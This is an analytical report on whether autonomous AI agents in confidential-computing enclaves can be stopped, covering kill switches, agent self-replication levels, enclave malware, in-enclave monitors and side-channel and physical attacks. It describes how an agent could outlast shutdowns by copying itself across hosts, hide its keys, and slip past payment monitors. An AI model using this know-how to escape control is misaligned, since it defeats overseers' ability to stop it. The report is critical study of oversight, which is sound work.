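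P5 gave Hu and colleagues a different description of the switch. If the value of an agent's coin fell for two weeks, its "health score" triggered and the server stopped running the agent. This rule removes agents that fail to make money, so it would not stop one that grew rich through fraud. Stopping that agent would take a person who noticed the fraud and could use the switch at will. On Spore.fun, this person would not have needed to read the agent's memory, because its posts and payments were public.

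X could silence an agent without touching its machine. It limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, with further limits for each half hour, and since April 2025 it has banned "inauthentic" accounts and behavior. The original Spore.fun agent averaged about 140 posts a day during the study, well under the daily limit. A more awkward rule, which Hu and Rong also describe, requires accounts that use X's developer interface to keep a verified phone number on file. tee_hee_he's program had removed any phone number because whoever held it might use it to recover the account. An agent that follows X's rule may therefore have to leave a human able to recover its account.

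The login method behind tee_hee_he has also become harder to use. In draft posts from December 2025, elizaOS (2025) said that it had withdrawn password logins for agents on X for legal reasons, and that it expected X's lawyers to get involved if it kept them. In the forum thread *Seers X AI agent*, the developer of a similar agent wrote that its design used a TEE and that X had taken it down for breaking a rule the developer could not identify. X can remove an agent's account based only on what the account posts, but the agent keeps its wallet and can continue to run.

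Suppliers of models and data can do more damage. A game developer, P4, told Hu and colleagues that most current agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data or access to outside services. Two other interviewees also described this as a way to shut agents down. tee_hee_he could not have written anything new without OpenRouter or a substitute. According to Hu and Rong, Spore.fun's agents used a model inside Phala's cluster, so one company supplied both the model and the machines.

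This control weakens when an agent can change suppliers. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) notes that some services already sell access to openly available models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. An agent with enough money could also rent a protected GPU and run such a model itself. No model supplier could then cut it off or read its prompts, though the agent would still depend on whoever rented it the GPU.

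### The claim that nobody can stop them

Hu's more recent papers describe these agents as far harder to control than the evidence from Spore.fun suggests. Hu and Fangting write that responsibility for an agent in a TEE is spread among model providers, chipmakers, computing networks and holders of its coins, "none of whom can stop it". Hu and Long cite Spore.fun as an example of agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them". Both papers are speculative design and present imaginary technical standards to provoke discussion, but these statements are about existing technology.

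The claim that humans could not reach in is fair if it means that they could not read or edit the protected memory from outside. The claim that nobody could stop the agents contradicts Hu's own study of Spore.fun, which describes the developers' kill switch and X's power over accounts. *Trustless Autonomy* contains the same contradiction. Hu and colleagues write in the discussion that developers cannot shut such agents down after deploying them, but P5 had told them about a kill switch that did so. Their comparison of agent types is more careful and lists decentralized agents as having no kill switch "by default".

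The overstatement seems to come from treating an agent in a TEE like a smart contract. Thousands of computers run a public blockchain, and each keeps its own copy of every contract. Hu and Fangting give the example of The DAO, a contract that people could halt in 2016 only through a disputed change to the entire network. A language model is far too large to run this way. One interviewee, P1, said that developers use TEEs because agents cannot run on a blockchain at all. The agent therefore runs on a machine that somebody owns and can switch off, even though the blockchain protects its money.

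*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a related distinction between intelligence autonomy, which an agent has if it can plan and act by itself, and execution autonomy, which it has if nobody can interrupt it. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy. Giving an agent a wallet increases neither kind, since the people who run its servers or its model can still turn them off.

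Hu and Fangting also argue that an agent on a blockchain cannot die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later. This does not fit Spore.fun, where unsuccessful agents had to destroy themselves and give up their money. Reviving an agent would also require a working copy of its software, access to its keys and a host willing to run it. Hu and Fangting accept that agents can be controlled where they deal with the rest of the economy. Websites can remove an agent's listings, companies that issue dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can freeze its funds, and data services can refuse to serve it.

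A more serious difficulty is making sure an agent stays stopped. P1 told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that nobody will start an agent again. tee_hee_he ran on only one machine, so unplugging that machine would have stopped it. An agent that gets its keys from a service like dstack's could continue on a second host, so somebody would also have to stop the service from releasing the keys. P5 said that such a service can put an agent's updates and execution under the control of a single keyholder, a group of keyholders or a vote on a blockchain. Whoever sets up the agent chooses among these.

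Much of this control therefore depends on the developers' cooperation. The developers of tee_hee_he and Spore.fun identified themselves and built in ways to intervene. P2, a developer at an organization that works on reducing blockchain risks, believed that developers who control whether an agent runs are legally responsible for what it does. Someone who wanted a harmful agent to survive could leave out the kill switch and stay anonymous. The model's supplier, the company renting out the machine and X could still act without that person's help, but they would first have to work out which account or customer was the agent. Spore.fun had made this easy by publishing a family tree.

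### How close agents are to supporting themselves

An agent would be harder to stop if it could earn its own living and move to a new host whenever it lost the old one. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to this point into four levels:

- At level 1, a human sponsor pays the agent's costs and can end it by shutting down the process.
- At level 2, the agent's expected revenue covers its spending on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on a particular host or account.
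- At level 3, the agent can rent new servers and copy itself to them. It persists if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down.
- At level 4, it also changes its own methods and code when platforms change their rules or a source of income dries up.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues concluded that no agent had reached level 4, though the necessary parts already existed. Agents could hold cryptocurrency, use it to pay for models and servers, and install software on the servers they rented. But they could not earn money reliably over long periods. Small mistakes accumulated during long tasks, and agents that rewrote their own instructions or code sometimes lost abilities.

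The paper bases this assessment partly on a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. That result is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The paper's other figures suggest that level 2 was already close for cheap, simple work. One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The developer MiniMax put the cost of running an agent on one of its models at about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. These numbers come from different systems and leave out some costs, so they show only that revenue and expenses were of similar size.

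The surviving Spore.fun agent had apparently reached roughly level 2, since it was designed to pay for its computing with money from its coin. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most depend on memecoins alone, and a platform can end that business by changing its policies. Reproducing did not take Spore.fun's agents to level 3, because parents and children all ran on Phala's cluster and their number did not protect them from Phala. A developer with the kill switch could also have ended all thirteen agents in far less time than the several months over which they were born.

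None of the four levels requires a TEE. An agent could spread copies of itself across ordinary servers and survive if it replaced lost copies fast enough. Confidential machines would still help it, because they are meant to hide its wallet keys and the addresses of its other copies from each host.

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. This seems right, but the first successful agents may still have an owner. Qu and colleagues expect developers to want a share of the profits and therefore to start with wallets they share with their agents. A developer could then hinder the agent by emptying the shared wallet.

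An agent that supports itself is not necessarily harmful. The essay *on the loose* adopts the term "self-sovereign" and distinguishes it from "rogue", but predicts that some agents will be both. The original Spore.fun agent held its own money, but it was not rogue during the study because its developers were known and could shut it down.

MoltBunker's makers advertise it as a runtime for agents, but this claim is unproven. The advertising is not evidence that independent operators run the machines, or that an agent has moved from one to another with its keys and paid for the move from its own earnings. The service might run on a few servers that one person could switch off. Attestation quotes from many hosts would not prove that the operators are independent, because a quote does not identify a machine's owner. Even if the runtime worked as advertised, an agent using it would still need an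 income, a model and accounts on other companies' platforms.

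## Refusing code the host cannot read: Intel's launch control and published measurements

A host that cannot read a running agent might still be able to refuse to start it. Intel built such a check, called launch control, into SGX, its enclave technology. At first Intel decided which enclaves could start. It later let machine owners decide, and Linux now allows every properly signed enclave to start.

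### Intel's approved signers

SGX came to Intel's processors in autumn 2015. Developers could test an enclave in debug mode, which lets the operating system read its memory. A production enclave, whose memory stays hidden, needed Intel's approval. The processor would run it only after an Intel program called the launch enclave issued a token for it.

Intel approved developers rather than their code. Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019) explain in *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX* that once Intel put a developer's signing key on a list, the developer could sign any enclave. A student had told them that getting a key onto the list was easy.

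Linux developers objected to the arrangement for other reasons. In *SGX notes from KS/LPC*, the kernel developer Lutomirski (2017) wrote that people apparently had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to learn how approval worked, and declined to sign one. Some people defended launch control as the foundation of trust in SGX, but Lutomirski called it "just licensing" because the protections would work equally well without it. Lutomirski left open whether it would keep malware out of enclaves. Intel's *Register Your Production Enclave* fits the licensing explanation. Developers need a commercial license whenever Intel approves the launch, but if the machine's owner approves it, they need one only to use Intel's attestation service.

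The rule also made SGX nearly useless for open-source software, whose users expect to change a program, rebuild it and run it without anyone's permission. Sakkinen (2019) recalled in *SGX Upstreaming Story* that Intel's first attempt to add SGX to Linux, in April 2016, allowed "only Intel blessed enclaves".

Intel responded with flexible launch control, which it describes as letting the platform's owner decide which enclaves run. The processor stores a hash of the key that may approve launches, and on newer chips the owner's software can replace Intel's hash with another. Lutomirski wanted owners to have a choice of policies, including accepting any ordinary enclave or only enclaves listed by hash. Linux does not restrict who can sign enclaves, as the Fedora Project confirms. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver changes the stored hash to match each enclave's own signing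 key just before starting it. In March 2026, Intel removed the old launch enclave and its list of approved signers from its Linux software (Intel, 2026).

Owners can still refuse an enclave, because only the operating system can create one, or a confidential virtual machine, because the host has to start it. But they lack a good reason to refuse one program and accept another. On Targon, for example, the operator starts a standard Ubuntu image, and the customer installs an agent later.

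### Malicious enclaves

Security researchers began to worry about enclaves before anyone could buy a processor that supported them. Davenport and Ford (2014), crediting earlier blog posts by the researcher Joanna Rutkowska, described in *SGX* how the owner of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) might use an enclave. A small, harmless-looking loader starts in an enclave on the victim's computer. It uses attestation to prove to the attacker's server that it is in a genuine enclave, then receives the encrypted malware and decrypts it there. Antivirus software cannot search the enclave's memory for known malicious code, and analysts cannot run the enclave in a simulated computer to study it. They can only watch its effects, such as the files it changes.

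A customer who wants to keep a trading program secret from an operator would use the same kind of loader, so a host cannot treat a loader as a sign of bad intent. Davenport and Ford also considered giving antivirus companies access to enclaves. They doubted it would work, because everyone would have to trust those companies absolutely and courts would end up deciding which companies deserved that trust.

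Others thought the danger exaggerated. *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice*, a 2016 Black Hat paper, pointed out that an enclave is far more limited than a normal program. It must rely on the ordinary application around it to open files or send data. An analyst might therefore learn what an enclave could do by examining that application.

Schwarz and colleagues showed that a malicious enclave can take control of the application that hosts it. SGX protects an enclave from its application, but the enclave can read and change the application's memory. The researchers placed a malicious enclave in a harmless application that gave it no way to request anything from outside. The enclave searched the application's memory without causing the errors that would normally reveal such a search, then made the application's own code act for it. The attack took 20.8 seconds on average and ended with the application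 creating a file and displaying a ransom message, in place of the encryption that real ransomware would carry out. The application's standard defenses against hijacking were on throughout.

Intel's approval of signers would not have stopped such an enclave. An approved developer could have signed it, or a harmless loader could have brought in its code later. An attacker could also have broken into an honest developer's systems. *Malware in the SGX supply chain* (Crăciun, Felber and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simple malware that infected an enclave after one computer had built it and before another signed it. The developer then unknowingly gave the infected enclave a valid signature.

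Later in 2019, Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss published a defense with Luca Mayr. *SGXJail* (Weiser, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) moves the enclave out of the application into a separate process. The enclave and the application exchange messages through a small area of shared memory, and the enclave can no longer reach the rest of the application's memory. An enclave that takes over its new process gains little, because a filter allows that process only two kinds of request to the operating system, one to coordinate messages and one to shut down.

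SGXJail adds about three microseconds to each call into an enclave but does not slow the work done inside, so the overall slowdown depends on how often the enclave communicates. The slowdown was below 3% at 10,000 outgoing calls per second of enclave work, about 11% at 50,000, and about 20% in the most demanding tests.

The defense confines an enclave without detecting whether it is malicious. Weiser and colleagues say it does not help if the application grants the enclave too many permissions, or if the enclave misuses computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that browses the web and makes payments needs broad permissions. Confinement could protect the host's other programs from such an agent, but not the people it contacts.

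Küçük, Moyle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, argue that enclaves are a poor choice for malware in any case. Ordinary malware already encrypts itself and hides inside legitimate programs, and antivirus companies have responded by watching behavior instead of relying on known code. An enclave adds restrictions without giving the attacker a new way into a computer. This argument is persuasive for Windows PCs, the paper's focus, but a customer on a rented host has no need to break in. A confidential virtual machine also contains a full operating system, so an agent there avoids an enclave's restrictions, and the host sees much less behavior than antivirus software on a PC does.

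These studies describe demonstrations rather than attacks on real victims. In 2019, Weiser and colleagues knew of proof-of-concept attacks and expected real ones to follow. In 2022, Küçük and colleagues still used "malware in the wild" to mean malware without enclaves. Neither group surveyed infected computers, so their papers do not establish whether criminals have used enclave malware since.

### Checking a measurement against published code

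Supporters of attestation argue that it can make hosted programs easier to inspect. *Verifying TEE Applications* argues that dstack, Phala's container software, lets anyone verify that a running program was built from published source code. On an ordinary server, the operator can look inside a container, but outsiders have to trust the operator's account of what it contains.

dstack also makes it harder to change a program secretly, because the hash of each new version must go into a public registry before the program can get its keys. A developer who promised not to read users' messages could not quietly install a version that did, provided that somebody had checked the approved code.

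Hashes are much better for recognizing approved programs than harmful ones. If hosts were told to refuse the measurement of a known fraudulent agent, the agent's owner could change one letter in the image and get a new measurement within minutes. Hosts that accept only measurements on an approved list would refuse the altered program, but they would also refuse every legitimate security update until someone approved it.

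Source code also reveals less about an agent than about most software. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, notes that developers fix the logic of an ordinary online service in advance, whereas text that an agent reads while running can redirect it. The survey adds that attestation is useful only to someone who can interpret the code identity being attested.

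### Two agents with the same measurement

Suppose two customers, a bicycle shop owner and a scammer, run the same open-source agent on the same kind of confidential machine. Each copy of the program starts, proves its measurement to a key management service and receives a key. It then downloads and decrypts three files that its owner has prepared: the model's weights, a page of instructions and a memory file.

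| | Shop's agent | Scammer's agent | What the shared measurement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | Published version | Published version | Both started with the same code |
| Weights | An open model | The same model, retrained to stop refusing harmful requests | Nothing |
| Instructions | Answer customers and pay suppliers | Befriend lonely people and ask them for money | Nothing |
| Memory after a month | Orders and invoices | Notes on victims | Nothing |
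| Payment limit in the code | $500 a day | $500 a day | Both started with the limit |

If the measured code enforces the payment limit and gives the agent no way to change it or spend the money by another route, an outsider can rely on the limit without knowing either customer. The same applies to any other fixed restriction in the starting program. But the outsider cannot tell from the measurement which agent is the scammer's.

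The program's developers could make it reveal more, because dstack applications can add their own data to a quote. The starting program could hash the weights and instructions it downloads and include the hashes. Outsiders would then see that the two agents differed. If the shop published its instructions, they could also confirm that its agent had started with them. The scammer would not publish its instructions, but neither would many honest companies, since instructions can contain trade secrets.

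Hashing the memory file would achieve even less, because the file changes with every conversation. A hash of Adam's or Eve's memory on Spore.fun would have shown that the memory had changed, but not how.

Legitimate software has the same problem. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* describes programs that assemble blockchain transactions and run other people's private trading strategies inside a TEE. These strategies are secret and change over time, so outsiders cannot inspect them and the enclave's measurement cannot include them.

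### Rules a network could set

A network could accept only programs with published source code and a verifiable build. The key management service could enforce this by refusing keys to anything else. That would be more dependable than asking each host to refuse, since hosts earn money by accepting work. The rule would exclude companies that keep their code private, and it would do little against the scammer, whose starting program is public. To stop the scammer, the network would also have to ban programs that load private code or data later. Weiser and colleagues object that a ban on loaders would end the use of enclaves to protect intellectual property. For agents, it would also rule out private instructions and memory, which are much of the reason to rent a confidential machine.

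Alternatively, the network could keep a list of approved measurements and have someone review each program before adding it. Chutes could add such a review when it builds and signs customers' images. Reviews would delay every update and give reviewers the kind of power over other people's software that Linux developers disliked Intel having. Several reviewers could share that power, much as several keyholders must approve changes to dstack's key service. Anyone with a machine could still join the network, but it would run only approved programs. Approving a general-purpose agent would also mean approving whatever instructions its users gave it.

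A required monitor inside the TEE would restrict what an agent does after it starts. The monitor would hold the wallet key and the passwords, so the agent could make payments and send messages only through it. It could enforce a spending limit, refuse known fraudulent addresses, or use a second model to look for signs of a scam. The monitor would be part of the measured image, so the key management service could withhold the wallet key from any machine that started without it.

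Forough and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement, in which one attested machine holds both an agent's credentials and the checks on its use of tools. They present it as a concept, not a description of current systems, and conclude that no established framework yet combines the parts into a complete system for agents. They list attesting a chain of agents that delegate work to one another as one of the open problems.

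Their survey also considers different adversaries, namely outside attackers, other customers on the same hardware, dishonest operators and compromised fellow agents. To stop the scammer, a network would need safeguards against the agent's own owner, whom confidential computing normally protects. The owner could not have administrator rights on the machine, because an administrator could switch off the monitor after the quote had shown that it started. Targon's virtual machines in their present form could not guarantee that the monitor stays on, because customers can log in and install what they like.

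Monitoring would take away some of the privacy that customers came for. A monitor that only counts payments needs little data, but one that looks for scams has to read conversations. Keeping its findings inside the TEE would protect the customer, but then only the monitor itself could act on them. Sending them to the network would create a channel that could leak private data. Researchers raised related objections to proposals for analysis software inside SGX enclaves. Weiser and colleagues asked who would choose the software and how to ensure that it did not reveal secrets. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) adds that users would have to trust the software's supplier and that the extra code would enlarge the part of the system that must be free of flaws.

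All these rules rely on genuine quotes, so an operator who could forge one could evade them. Lists of approved machines would help against forgery, but they identify who holds a host, not what it runs. A monitor also controls only the keys and accounts it holds. The scammer's agent could ask victims to pay into a wallet on another computer, and the monitor would have to detect the request from the conversation alone.

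## TDXRay: what a host can still learn from outside

The scammer's agent runs on the operator's hardware, so the operator can observe the power it draws, the traffic it sends and its use of the parts of the processor it shares with the host's own software. The operator can observe these even though the scammer's memory is encrypted and a measurement can't be used to identify which customer is the scammer. In 2026, researchers used such observations to recover text sent to a language model inside an Intel TDX machine.

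### Side channels

A side channel is an indirect effect of a computation that reveals something about the data it handles. Encryption hides the contents of a confidential machine's memory, but the host can still observe which parts of the memory the machine uses, much as someone outside a house at night can tell from the lights which rooms people are using.

Host and guest share the processor's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. The host cannot read the guest's data, but trying takes longer if the guest has just used that piece of memory. By timing these attempts, the host can work out which parts of memory the guest has been using. The host also manages the guest's memory and decides when the guest runs, so it can pause the guest at useful moments.

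Intel leaves these attacks out of its threat model for TDX and expects software developers to deal with them. It has still added some defenses, including one against single-stepping, in which a host interrupts a guest after every instruction. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) exploited a flaw in that defense to single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy.

### Recovering prompts from a TDX machine

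In *TDXRay*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues acted as a malicious operator who controls all the host's software but never opens the machine. The researchers, from UC San Diego, the German research center CISPA and Google, tested three generations of Intel server processors and found leaks in all three.

The TDXRay tool combines two kinds of observation. TDX lets a host temporarily block parts of a guest's memory, which hosts need to do when moving a guest to another server, for example. When the guest tries to access a blocked page (usually 4 kilobytes), it stops, and the host learns which page it was. The host then checks the cache to see which 64-byte pieces of that page the guest used. Repeating this gives the host a list of the memory locations the program accessed, in order, but not their contents.

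When the guest runs a language model, that list is enough for the host to recover text. Before the model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up a number for each one in a table. The tables of open models are public. If the guest reads the part of the table that holds "invoice", the host can infer that the prompt probably contains that word. The lookup usually happens on the CPU, so a protected GPU does not prevent the attack.

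The host first has to find the table in the guest's memory by sending its own prompts and watching which pages the guest uses. With Llama 3.2, a small open model, this took about six hours and would need roughly 4,000 prompts, though the researchers describe ways to reduce that number. The table stays in the same place until the program restarts, and the host can recover each later prompt from a single pass.

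To measure accuracy, Hornetz and colleagues assumed that the host had already found the table. They gave each of two models 500 one-sentence questions and 500 invented customer profiles.

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
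| Profiles that gave up complete credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that gave up a US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

For the questions, a second language model separated the prompt from stray fragments in the raw output. The user would hardly notice the attack, because tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

The study provides less evidence about wallet keys and weights. The researchers recovered part of an encryption key, but they attacked an old routine that is used as a standard test because it is known to leak. Its makers disable it by default. A wallet program that uses routines written to avoid such leaks should not lose its key this way. The attack did not recover any weights.

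### Could an operator use it to find a harmful agent?

If the scammer's agent from the earlier example runs its own model, the agent's instructions pass through a tokenizer, and an operator using TDXRay might be able to read them.

For the attack to work, the model must run on the operator's host, because an agent like tee_hee_he, which sent its prompts to an outside service, may never use a tokenizer on its own machine. The model's table must also be public, as it usually is even for privately retrained versions of open models. The operator also needs a way to send test prompts. An agent that talks only to its owner would not provide one, but an agent that answers strangers on X might. A network like Chutes, which sells answers to anyone, might too, if the requests reached the operator's own machine.

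The test setup was also simpler than a commercial service. Hornetz and colleagues tested one program, llama.cpp, in a guest with a single processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and ran the models entirely on the CPU. A server that handles many prompts at once would leave a messier record. The researchers expect a model's answers to leak in a similar way but did not test this, and they did not try the attack on Targon, Chutes or Phala. On Targon's newer hosts, TargonOS might stop an operator from installing such a tool.

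### The replies

In an announcement on April 2, 2026, also titled *TDXRay*, Intel wrote that software inside the TEE can prevent this type of attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD published a notice under the same title on May 12. AMD considers all the techniques in the paper known and outside the threat model for SEV-SNP. It recommends that developers avoid code whose memory use depends on secrets. The four techniques rely on features of Intel's hardware, but AMD's notice shows that its customers should not expect protection from this kind of attack either.

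Intel's answer is accurate about the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues built a table whose pattern of use looks the same whichever word the program retrieves. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds, far less than a model needs to answer a short prompt. But a confidential virtual machine also contains an entire operating system and whatever the customer installs, and developers would have to find and rewrite every part whose memory use leaks information. A guest cannot stop the host from blocking pages, and removing the cache channel at its source would require new hardware.

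On the project's website, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) list six AI companies that they notified in November 2025: Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. None of them is known to have replied directly in public. Five of the nine researchers work at Google. A third-party page, sysdesign-wiki's *TDXray (side-channel research)*, quotes a Google post of May 27 that cites the study and says researchers regularly discover such weaknesses in TEEs.

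### Signals that need no attack

An operator needs only a power meter to see when the machine is under heavy load. Steady full load for days suggests training or cryptocurrency mining, and short bursts suggest a model answering requests. Power use doesn't reveal what the requests are about.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much GPU activity can reveal, though it studied ordinary servers with no TEE. The experiment treated two GPUs in one server as if they were rented to different customers, one of whom spied on the other. The spy timed its own reads from the server's memory, which slowed down while the other customer's model was writing there. From the length of each slowdown, the spy could rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), but only when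 it could tell where one answer ended and the next began. It could not find those boundaries in three of nine runs with the larger models. The spy found no measurable leak in a widely used production setup.

The spy could sometimes tell when the model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are short. With one model of 14 billion weights, two of three runs gave balanced accuracies of 65% and 82%, where guessing gives 50%, and the third run failed. This would be a poor way to find the scammer, whose model no longer refuses. The timing method mostly did no better than a plain measure of GPU load at sorting answers into short, medium and long, so an operator may learn about as much from the load alone.

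Network destinations are more informative. A machine that contacts thousands of mail servers in an hour is probably sending spam, and one that connects constantly to a mining pool is probably mining. But the bicycle shop's agent and the scammer's agent may use the same messaging service, model supplier and payment company. Either could also send everything through a VPN, so the operator would see only one destination.

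An operator on Targon or Chutes learns little from payments, because customers pay the company rather than the host. The company can link a payment to an account and see whether that account has caused trouble before. Of these signals, only complaints from victims describe what the program did. If a complaint gives an internet address and a time, the operator may be able to identify the machine without reading its memory.

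### What encrypted traffic gives away

The size and timing of encrypted packets also reveal information. Language model services usually send answers in small pieces as the model produces them, and a longer piece makes a larger packet. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes earlier work that used sequences of packet sizes to reconstruct answers. Large providers have since begun to group pieces or pad them with extra data.

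In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could recognize a conversation's topic. They sent 28 commercial models many versions of one question, whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, their classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that were correct. Amazon's models leaked the least, scoring 71 to 78%. Random padding lowered the score for one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%.

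Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify models, kinds of prompt and the work of whole teams of agents:

- Identifying which of ten models had answered reached 97.7% balanced accuracy, an average error of 2.3%. It fell to 92% with twenty models.
- Sorting prompts into six categories reached 76.7% accuracy. With only the answers to go on, and prompts the classifier had never seen, it was right 67.4% of the time and wrong 32.6%.
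- Identifying which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing reached up to 90.7%. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic managed 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organized. A classifier trained on one form of organization and tested on the other managed 52%.

Both studies used models on ordinary machines, but a TEE would probably make little difference because memory encryption does not change the packets that leave the machine. A more important limit is that Pouryousef and colleagues' classifiers always assigned a label from a fixed list of models or tasks included in their training data. A real operator would encounter programs outside these categories, and "fraud" was not one of the tasks.

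### One harmful program in 10,000

High accuracy is not enough to find something rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 programs on a network is harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful programs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million programs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
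| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. An operator who shut down every program that triggered an alarm would cut off about 111 honest customers for each harmful one. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000 harmless programs.

Published classifiers fall far short of that. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier used only the answers to sort prompts into six categories, one of which was adversarial requests. It found 71% of the adversarial prompts, and 66% of the prompts it labeled adversarial were. A sixth of all prompts in the test were adversarial, so these figures imply false alarms on about 7% of the other prompts. At those rates, if only 1 prompt in 10,000 were adversarial, about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be right.

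McDonald and Bar Or's figures look much better. They project that for 17 models, an observer could find 5 to 20% of the money-laundering questions among 10,000 times as many others with no false alarms. Missing most of the targets to avoid false alarms is sensible, but their data cannot establish a false-alarm rate that low. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, with 20% of targets found, only about 7% of alarms would be right. Even a correct alarm would be weak evidence of a crime, because most people who ask whether money laundering is legal are not laundering money. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

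These signals are more useful once somebody has complained. Suppose half of all complaints are justified, and the operator applies the same 90%-and-1% detector to a machine that someone has complained about. If the detector raises an alarm, the chance that the program is harmful is about 99%. This holds only if the complaint and the alarm are independent, which they may not be, since a crowd of angry users could produce both the complaints and the unusual traffic.

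### How hosts find out about abuse

Ordinary hosting companies already depend heavily on outsiders to report illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these companies to publish reports on it. *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency*, a third-party summary, lists 3,296,689 reports received by Europe's largest hosting company between February 17 and December 31, 2024, of which 923,765 fell under the act. According to the summary, OVHcloud cannot see its customers' data or remove selected parts of it. Free, a French internet company, wrote in its 2024 report that when it acts as a host, it is not responsible for monitoring or checking what customers publish.

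Some hosts also look for abuse themselves. The 2025 report of the Dutch host Worldstream (2026) covers both outside notices and measures the company took on its own initiative. Google's memory scanner is the clearest example of actual inspection. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* is meant to protect customers against cryptocurrency mining that the scanner fails to detect, but it excludes confidential virtual machines.

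This evidence suggests that outside reports matter more than inspection at ordinary hosts, though it cannot show what share of abuse each uncovers. A count of reports may include unjustified ones, and it leaves out abuse that nobody notices. Inspection works best for abuse such as secret mining on a hijacked account, which strangers have no reason to report. An agent that defrauds people or attacks other computers has victims outside the machine, who can complain even if its memory is encrypted. An agent that quietly copies itself or saves money might draw no complaints until it does harm.

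### Who would benefit from an open channel

If networks left side channels like TDXRay's open, operators, and researchers who joined as operators, could use them to search for harmful agents. But the same search would expose the bicycle shop's customers as well as the scammer's instructions. The credit card numbers in Hornetz and colleagues' test came from the kind of record that an honest business would rent a confidential machine to protect.

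The operators most likely to use TDXRay are those who want to steal from their customers, because stolen card details or trading plans are worth money, whereas reporting a scammer loses the operator a paying customer. The channel also wouldn't stay open for the most dangerous agents. Their developers could install the protected tokenizer or run a monitor inside the guest to detect the unusual number of page faults and cache misses that TDXRay causes. Customers who installed standard software would remain exposed.

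Closing the channel protects the scammer as well as the shop. This drawback is real but probably small, because operators have little reason to search, and harmful programs are so rare that most of what they read would belong to honest customers. Whether to pad traffic is harder to decide, because packet patterns can help confirm a complaint and one method of hiding them doubles or triples the data sent. With either measure, a victim could still report an address and the operator could still switch off the machine behind it.

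## WireTap and TEE.fail: physical attacks that forge a machine's credentials

An operator can use TDXRay without opening the server. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers showed that an operator who does open it can do much more. Each group placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, so that the module's encrypted data passed through the board. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used theirs only to observe the data. With two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, they copied the secret keys that Intel servers use to sign attestation quotes. Anyone who holds such a key can forge a confidential machine's credentials for an ordinary machine, whose operator can read its data.

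### What Intel gave up to make enclaves bigger

The first version of SGX, built for PCs, had a defense against this kind of eavesdropping. The processor kept counters for the enclave's memory in a tree whose top never left the chip, and updated them with every write. If somebody put old ciphertext back into memory, it didn't match its counter and the processor detected the change. The encryption also varied with every write, so storing the same value twice produced different ciphertexts. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defenses against physical attacks, this variation is why the PC version resisted such attacks.

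The counters took up memory, and checking them slowed programs down. *SecScale* (2024) gives the practical limit as 128 to 256 megabytes per enclave, far too little for a large language model. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel explain why the company did not simply extend the tree. Each new level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory but gives the processor more to fetch and check. Growing from 256 megabytes to the 512 gigabytes that server enclaves later reached would have taken four more levels.

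Intel left the tree out of its larger server processors. The paper, which Intel first published in March 2021, compares the two designs. Both protect memory against hostile software. The server design has no defense against hardware attacks that tamper with memory or replay it by putting old data back. It still keeps data secret from hostile hardware, but a note beneath the comparison limits this to attackers who see the ciphertext only once, and not while the data is changing. This excludes an operator with an interposer, who can watch the data change for days.

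### Reading a secret from repeated ciphertext

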